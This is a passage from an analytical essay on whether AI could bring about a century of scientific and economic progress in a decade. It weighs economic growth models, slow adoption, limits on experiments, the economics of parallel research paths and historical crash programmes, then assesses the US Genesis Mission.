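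These are one-off gains that leave out new inventions. In a fuller model, Jones and Tonetti let automation speed up research, which then makes further automation possible. If machines keep improving relative to workers as they have across American business since 1950, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy behaves like the computer industry, growth approaches 10% a year by 2040, and income in the model becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always require people. A century of productivity growth in a decade would require 13% a year, which is faster than growth in 2040 even in this second case.

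The model is a useful warning, but its numbers are uncertain. To measure past automation, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over and when, a step they call heroic. On their main estimate, machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers at the same tasks. If the true rate of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, that minimum falls to 0.1 points. Their estimates also come from a period when machines could not do most kinds of thinking. Companies have had little reason to reorganise their work around almost free expert thinking, and doing so might raise the elasticity.

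History shows that making one input very cheap can have a limited effect on productivity. Jones points out in *AI and Our Economic Future* that desktop computers now have 100 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, but people are not 100 million times as productive. Computers became extremely good at calculation, but people still had to decide what to calculate.

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes much of their disagreement to how seriously each group takes weak links. The blog post Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, because its author expects automation to arrive much sooner than Jones and Tonetti allow. The growth figure is only a forecast, but the post identifies a real gap in their model, since the historical pace of automation is a poor guide if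 AI can do a researcher's whole job within a few years.

*Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) reviewed nine objections to explosive economic growth and concluded that none decisively ruled out a tenfold acceleration. It also concluded that high confidence in such an acceleration was unjustified, partly because regulation could slow it and because land, energy and equipment are hard to accumulate quickly. That still seems right, because AI has become far better at thinking since then, but nobody has shown that the physical economy can expand as fast.

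### Slow adoption

An invention doesn't raise productivity until people use it, as the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They separate advances in AI methods from the development of useful products, and both from the slower process of changing how people and organisations work. Factories took about forty years to gain much from electricity because their owners had to redesign buildings and production lines, not just replace a steam engine with a motor. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades for similar reasons, with especially slow adoption where mistakes are dangerous.

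The American growth record supports them. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) notes that none of the great inventions of the past 150 years seems to have changed the country's long-run growth rate of about 2% a year. It may have taken all of them just to keep growth at that rate. But none of those inventions could do research, so the record is much better evidence of how quickly people adopt a technology than of how quickly AI could invent new ones.

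MacAskill and Moorhouse measure progress by total factor productivity, which rises only when companies use new technology, so slow adoption is a serious problem for their forecast. The world could produce a century's worth of new designs in ten years and still have most of its old factories, hospitals and power stations. Much of the progress would then not show up in the productivity figures.

Slow adoption can also slow invention itself. Wartime doctors learned how to use atabrine safely by giving it to large numbers of people, and shipyards improved their methods by building ships. Some inventions also need earlier ones to become cheap and common first. Researchers could train today's neural networks only because decades of computer sales had paid for better chips. AI might shorten this process by testing designs before anyone builds them, but it can't get experience from products that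 nobody uses.

### Could experiments keep up?

MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that experiments and equipment would slow progress, but for several reasons they don't expect the delay to prevent a century's worth of it in a decade.

Researchers with abundant AI could choose their experiments much better. If a trial is slow and expensive, it is worth devoting the equivalent of millions of years of thought to designing it and analysing the results. Jaffe and Sherburn's test, in which the best AI model was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempts, is some evidence for this. If AI could cut the time that experiments take by the same factor, the project that is 60% thinking would be compressed by a factor of nearly 6 instead of 2.5. But the test covered computer experiments in AI research and measured computing power, not time. And however well it is designed, a vaccine trial still has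 to wait for infections, and a six-month trial can't detect a side effect that takes two years to appear.

Simulation could replace some experiments. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that it could often do so in materials science, biochemistry, robotics and several other fields, but they don't estimate how many. It works best when scientists already know the rules that govern a system or have plenty of measurements for an AI to learn from. AlphaFold had decades of measurements, whereas the F-1's engineers had no accurate equations and had to test-fire the engine. A simulation of something new can also contain errors that only an experiment would reveal. Simulation is therefore likely to greatly reduce the number of candidates that need testing, but final tests will still be necessary.

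Robots could run far more experiments than people do. MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote in 2025 that general-purpose robots were about as dexterous as an extremely drunk person. They saw controlling them as mainly a software problem, which better AI should help solve. A robotic arm under human control can already peel a quail's egg without breaking the membrane, so the hardware can be precise enough for delicate work.

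Robots would also have to become cheap. MacAskill and Moorhouse point to solar panels, whose price per watt has fallen more than 200-fold since 1976 as total capacity grew more than 100,000-fold, or about 27% for each doubling of capacity. If robots followed the same curve, total production would have to grow about 150-fold for the price to fall tenfold, which would take a decade if production to date doubled every 17 months. That pace is demanding, and people would have to build many of the early robots, so the largest benefits would probably come late in the decade.

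Many robots working in parallel could sometimes shorten a sequence of experiments, even though they can't make a cell divide faster. Suppose each experiment has ten possible results, and each result calls for a different next experiment. Robots could run every possible follow-up at once. Doing four steps at the same time would take 1,111 experiments (1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000) instead of 4. The sequence would then run four times as fast, which is what the project with 60% thinking needs to become ten times as fast overall. Like the Manhattan Project's parallel approaches, this trades money for time, but the cost rises about tenfold with each extra step. It also fails when a later experiment needs something that an earlier one produces, such as a mouse that has reached old age.

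The theory is less encouraging if robots can't do everything. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) analyses an economy in which some physical tasks are essential to growth. If machines can't do one of these tasks at any price, the economy keeps depending on human labour even with unlimited computing power. Whether such a task exists is an open question about robotics that can't be resolved using the model. In a ten-year forecast, a task that takes robots fifteen years to master would have much the same effect as one they could never do.

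MacAskill and Moorhouse's remaining reply, that slow fields don't matter if fast ones raise the average, is their weakest if progress is measured by total factor productivity. Suppose AI speeds up fields that account for a fifth of the economy and the rest improves at the usual 1.25% a year. If each field kept its share of spending, the fast ones would need to become about 300 times as productive to complete a century of progress in ten years. But their share would probably shrink as their products became cheap. At an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, even infinite productivity in the fast fields would raise the total by only about 42% over the decade, or 28 years of ordinary progress. To achieve a century's worth, the fast fields would have to speed up the slow ones too, for example by designing better instruments, robots and trials.

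## What the fast cases had in common, and whether AI could match it

If AI is to speed up slow physical fields as well as fast ones, people will have to supply much more than good ideas. Past crash programmes show what else can be needed, and the table compares the main ones, with the successes first and money not adjusted for inflation. It leaves out South Korean industry and the Soviet bomb because they were catching up with technology that already existed elsewhere.

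| Programme | Groundwork | Defined goal | Parallel approaches | Overlapping stages | Money | Committed buyer | Main risk accepted | What it compressed | Did the pace last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | Fission physics | Yes | Five ways to make bomb material | Yes | $1.9 billion | US Army | Useless factories | Fission to first bomb | Costs kept falling |
| Microwave radar | Pulse radar, magnetron | Yes | Few | Little | $130 million for research | Armed forces | Faults in early sets | Engineering | Patenting dipped, then grew |
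| Penicillin from mould | Working drug, deep tanks | Yes | Mould and synthesis | Yes | $30 million for plants | Government | Plants that synthesis might make obsolete | Mass production | More antibiotics followed |
| Apollo | Large rockets, F-1 engine under way | Yes | Only for parts such as the injector | Yes | $25.8 billion | NASA | Astronauts' lives | First landing | No |
| Covid-19 vaccines | mRNA, lipid particles, spike | Yes | Six vaccines | Yes | $13 billion | Governments | Wasted doses, less safety data at first | Trials and production | No |
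| *Synthetic penicillin* | Structure unknown | Yes | Many laboratories, same obstacle | No | Little government money | Armed forces | Slower investment in mould | Nothing in time | No |
| *Cancer cure by 1976* | Causes unknown | Too broad | Many projects | Screening before full assessment | About $300 million a year | No single buyer | Unnecessary surgery | Little by 1976 | Faster gains decades later |
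| *Fifth Generation* | Logic programming, unproven for AI | Vague | No | No | $417 million | No | Reliance on one approach | Parallel machines | No |
| *Nuclear aircraft* | Reactors, but no light shield | Kept changing | Two engines, same obstacle | Yes | $1.04 billion | Air Force, on and off | Wasted buildings | No flight | No |

All five successes had groundwork, a clear goal and a committed buyer. The buyer mattered even when the government didn't pay for the work. Gross and Sampat report that private companies put up nearly three-quarters of the $30 million spent on penicillin plants. The government was their main wartime customer and paid their costs plus a profit.

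Neither money nor a committed buyer was enough to make a project succeed. The nuclear aircraft failed despite costing eight times as much as wartime radar research, before adjusting for inflation. Synthetic penicillin failed even though the armed forces badly wanted it.

Groundwork is the clearest difference, but it is easier to recognise in hindsight. In early 1942 the United States had no working reactor and only tiny samples of bomb material. If the Manhattan Project had failed, historians might say it lacked the groundwork. A fairer test is whether engineers could list what they needed and measure their progress on each item. The bomb's designers could do this for most of their problems, while cancer researchers in 1971 could not. Nine hand-picked cases can't show which feature mattered most.

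### What it costs to hurry

Scherer (2011), in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, describes three ways to finish a project sooner by spending more. Managers can add talented people, although each addition helps less than the last. They can overlap stages, at the risk of starting one before learning everything useful from the previous one. Or they can try several approaches in parallel.

General Bernard Schriever, who ran the US Air Force's ballistic missile programme, told Scherer that the quickest approach was also the cheapest. This can be true of a very slow project, which has to pay for staff and buildings for longer. Beyond some point, though, each month saved costs more than the last. It makes sense to keep speeding up until saving another month costs as much as that month is worth. Getting a Covid-19 vaccine a month sooner was worth so much that even very wasteful spending to save time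 was justified.

Parallel approaches are easiest to analyse if their chances of success are independent. Suppose a project has five possible methods, each with a 30% chance of working. All five fail with a probability of 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 17%, so there is an 83% chance that at least one succeeds. Scherer (1966), in *Time-Cost Tradeoffs in Uncertain Empirical Research Projects*, gives the general formula, in which *q* is each method's chance of failure and *N* is the number of methods:

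Chance of success = 1 − q^N

Trying the methods one at a time gives the same 83%, but takes longer. The next table assumes that each method takes a year and costs $100 million, the amount American officials in May 1942 expected each way of making bomb material to cost.

| | All five at once | One at a time, stopping at the first success |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 83% | 83% |
| Average cost | $500 million | $277 million |
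| Average time | 1 year | 2.8 years |

Hurrying makes the search 2.8 times as fast and 1.8 times as expensive. A sixth method would raise the chance of success by 5 percentage points, but a tenth would raise it by only 1.2 points. The tenth is worth trying only if success is worth more than about 80 times the method's cost.

Parallel approaches can even save money. Scherer retells a 1961 example by the economist Richard Nelson, in which an air force wants a new fighter. Building and flying a prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. The design has a 40% chance of being good. Finishing a good design costs another $50 million and takes another 20 months, while finishing a bad one costs another $100 million and takes another 50 months. The air force can build several prototypes at once and finish a good one if there is one.

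| Prototypes built at once | Average total cost | Average total time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $90 million | 58 months |
| 2 | $88 million | 51 months |
| 3 | $91 million | 46 months |
| 4 | $96 million | 44 months |
| 5 | $104 million | 42 months |

Building two prototypes at once is quicker and cheaper than building one, because the second often saves the air force from finishing a bad design. If each month of delay costs $1 million, three are best. Scherer points out that Nelson left out the cheaper option of building one prototype and trying another only if the first is bad. With up to three attempts, this costs $80 million on average but takes 66 months, so finishing sooner still costs more.

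Nelson (1959), in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, concluded that parallel approaches make most sense when the advance is large, nobody knows which design is best, and prototypes are cheap compared with the whole system. AI could make early designs much cheaper, which is a reason to try many more of them. But in the fighter example, even an unlimited number of free prototypes would only cut the average time from 58 months to 40, a compression factor of about 1.5, because the air force would still need 20 months to build and test the prototypes and 20 more to finish the best one.

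### Why real methods fail together

The 83% in the first example is too high for most real projects, because one obstacle can make several methods fail. Suppose there is a 40% chance that some unknown fact of nature makes all five fail. Without such an obstacle, each has a 50% chance. Each method still has a 30% chance overall (0.6 × 0.5), but the chance that at least one succeeds falls to 58%. Adding a hundred more methods could not raise it above 60%. The nuclear aircraft had this problem, since both of its engine designs needed a heavy shield.

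The people working on different methods can also make those methods less independent. Scherer noted in 1966 that teams within one organisation tend to follow the ideas its professional leaders favour, and may leave out promising but unusual approaches. Rival teams may need the same scarce staff and materials.

A million copies of one AI model could have this problem in an extreme form, because they would share the same training and blind spots. Developers could instruct copies to pursue different ideas, and rival companies could check one another's work, but a million AI researchers may still make far fewer than a million independent attempts.

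Dependence can occasionally help, because some methods work better together. The Manhattan Project produced enriched uranium by feeding the output of some methods into another. Teams can also learn from one another's mistakes if someone shares the results.

### Advantages that wartime research had

Gross and Sampat think wartime research offers useful lessons for other emergencies, but they warn against treating it as a model for every problem. Wartime research benefited from several conditions that may be hard to repeat.

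The first common feature was a clear need. Military officers could tell researchers which problems mattered and whether a device solved them. The second was a single main customer, which NBER's *Crisis Innovation* calls an "anchor customer". The armed forces could buy a new device in bulk and order people to use it. By contrast, a technology for reducing carbon emissions has to suit millions of companies and households, many of which already own equipment that works.

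Wartime researchers also had existing science to draw on and were willing to change what they worked on. The United States had conscripted more than ten million men, so nearly every scientist had friends or relatives in danger. The country's research community was still small enough for Bush and his colleagues to know most of the best people. They had more than a year to prepare before the country entered the war, and enemy bombers never reached its factories.

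Even a successful crash programme can leave much of a crisis unaddressed. Gross and Sampat (2023) point out in *Calls for new Manhattan Projects overlook crucial aspects* that the United States had no equivalent of Operation Warp Speed for Covid-19 tests, treatments or making schools safe. A vaccine effort was easier to organise because the government could define the product and buy it.

We can't rerun the war without one of these advantages, so we can't know which were essential. Much of the evidence also comes from people who helped run the programmes and had reason to think well of them. But the list is useful for judging AI, which could provide huge numbers of willing researchers without providing customers.

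### Five conditions for an AI-driven acceleration

A century of progress in a decade would require something like the successful programmes to run in many fields at once. The table lists five conditions, how close the world is to meeting them in late 2026, and a reasonable test for each.

| Condition | Late 2026 | What would count as meeting it |
|---|---|---|
| AI can do whole research projects | AI solves famous problems in mathematics, but OpenAI's agents complete less than half of the research tasks staff give them that would take a person two to four hours | In several experimental sciences, AI chooses a question, runs a project lasting months and gets a result that other laboratories confirm |
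| Enough computing power | Capacity is growing fast, but AI companies still can't test all their ideas | Once AI matches human research effort, the total more than doubles every year for a decade |
| Laboratories and factories that scale | Robots can do precise work under human control, but nobody has shown that they can run and expand laboratories of every kind | Laboratories run ten times as many useful experiments a year, and factories can quickly make what they invent |
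| Faster testing and approval | Covid-19 vaccines took less than a year, but later mRNA vaccines took much longer | New drugs routinely go from first human dose to approval in two or three years, without an emergency |
| Buyers for the results | Companies spend heavily on AI, but the gains in productivity are small so far | Customers in many fields commit to buying new products early and replace equipment that still works |

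The test for computing power, which comes from MacAskill and Moorhouse's growth equation, is growth of 2.2-fold a year, enough to raise research effort 2,700-fold over a decade. Their conservative projection is fivefold a year, so growth could fall somewhat short of that and still meet this condition.

The first two conditions are the closest to being met. AI companies can work on these themselves and expect to profit from doing so. The other three also depend on regulators, hospitals, builders and customers, and progress on them has been much slower.

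Not every field needs all five. Mathematics needs only the first two, and software also needs buyers but few laboratories. A new industrial material needs factories but may not need the kind of approval a drug does. Medicine needs all five, which makes Amodei's forecast harder to fulfil than a similar one about mathematics.

In slow fields, the conditions would also have to hold near the start of the decade. If drugs still take eight years to test, one that enters trials in the fourth year will arrive too late to count. Meeting all the conditions only by the end of the decade would mainly benefit the following one.

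### The Genesis Mission

The US government is already trying to use AI to speed up many fields of science at once. President Trump created the Genesis Mission by executive order on 24 November 2025 and put the Department of Energy in charge. In an announcement from NETL, one of the department's laboratories, Energy Secretary Chris Wright compared the mission to the Manhattan Project and Apollo.

The mission's main goal is to double the productivity and impact of American research within a decade. This is far more modest than the AI forecasts. If researchers' annual output grew by a constant percentage and doubled over ten years, the decade would bring about 14 years of ordinary progress, a compression factor of 1.4. Doubling output on the first day would give a factor of 2.

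The Department of Energy plans to connect its supercomputers, scientific instruments and data in one platform that AI systems can use. Its supercomputers can together do more than 4 billion trillion low-precision calculations a second, according to Myshatyn's *Genesis Mission* (2026). In February 2026 the department published 26 challenges for the Genesis Mission (Nuclear News, *DOE publishes 26 Genesis Mission AI challenges for energy and national security*, 2026).

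Axios' *What's next for the Genesis Mission* (2026) reports that Darío Gil, who leads the mission, wants quantum computers that are not prone to errors by 2028, commercially viable fusion power plants in the 2030s and 100,000 trained scientists and engineers within a decade. These dated targets are easier to check than a doubling of productivity, which has no agreed measure. The research group IFP recommends offering quantifiable outcomes, and its *Picking the right challenges for Genesis Mission* also urges Congress to require clarity about the mission's concrete goals before supporting it.

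The Genesis Mission's funding is substantial but smaller than that of the largest crash programmes. *US outlines its $5 billion Genesis Mission to boost science with AI* (Washenko, 2026) reports that several federal agencies are contributing. Five billion dollars is less than half of what Operation Warp Speed had committed by the end of 2020, and less than a sixth of the Manhattan Project's inflation-adjusted cost. In July the Department of Energy (2026) announced another $800 million in commitments from partners.

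That funding may not last. In Axios' *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* (2026), Gil said that for the mission to survive political change, Congress would have to provide more money for science and pass a law establishing the mission. *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026) reports that Gil disputes claims that his office is diverting research funds to Genesis. If those claims are right, part of the mission's progress will come at the expense of other science, as wartime progress did.

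Gil said researchers had submitted more than 5,000 proposals to the mission, a record for the Department of Energy. The department had chosen 297 projects by October, according to its *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). The platform has moved more slowly. FedScoop (2026) reports that officials demonstrated it on 22 July after several delays and false starts, and that around 278 teams would get access.

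The Department of Energy's own summary of the first year describes the capabilities, partnerships and community it has built, but lists no discoveries. One year is too short to judge a ten-year programme, especially one that chose its first projects only in July. Fermi's reactor first ran eleven months after Roosevelt approved the bomb project, but his team had been working towards it for years.

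Genesis has strong groundwork in the department's computers, instruments and data. It lacks the single clear goal that the successful programmes had, and many of its 297 projects may address different problems rather than try parallel approaches to the same one. It also has no committed buyer for much of what it is meant to produce. The government can use better tools for maintaining nuclear weapons, but electricity companies will decide whether to buy fusion plants.

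### Adding researchers instead of moving them

Every past crash programme had to recruit from a limited supply of skilled people. In the Second World War, the United States got radar and the atomic bomb sooner partly by putting off other discoveries. *Crisis Innovation Policy from World War II to COVID-19* (Gross and Sampat, 2021) quotes James Conant, a leader of American war research, who wrote that "further advances in pure science for the most part were suspended" during the war.

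AI could greatly weaken this trade-off. If an AI system could do a physicist's work, a government could assign a million copies to fusion without taking anyone away from cancer research. It could also have AI work on groundwork and applications at the same time, which Bush and Conant thought they had no time to do. No historical programme is a close precedent for this, so their modest compression factors don't firmly limit what AI could achieve.

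An AI workforce might also keep up its pace for longer. After Apollo, engineers left for other jobs and took much of their experience with them. A company can store a trained AI model, along with records of everything it tried, and run it again years later. The company would still lose some practical knowledge if the people who built and repaired the equipment moved on.

But extra researchers would also need laboratories, and equipping them would be harder in a general acceleration than in a single crash programme. The Manhattan Project could get scarce materials by taking priority over other work, as penicillin plants did from 1943, but the government could not have given every field priority over all the others. In 1966 NASA received 4.4% of federal spending, so 23 programmes of that size would have used up the entire budget. To speed up most fields at once, a country would have to increase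 its total supply of equipment, materials and electricity, because there would be few other fields left to take them from.
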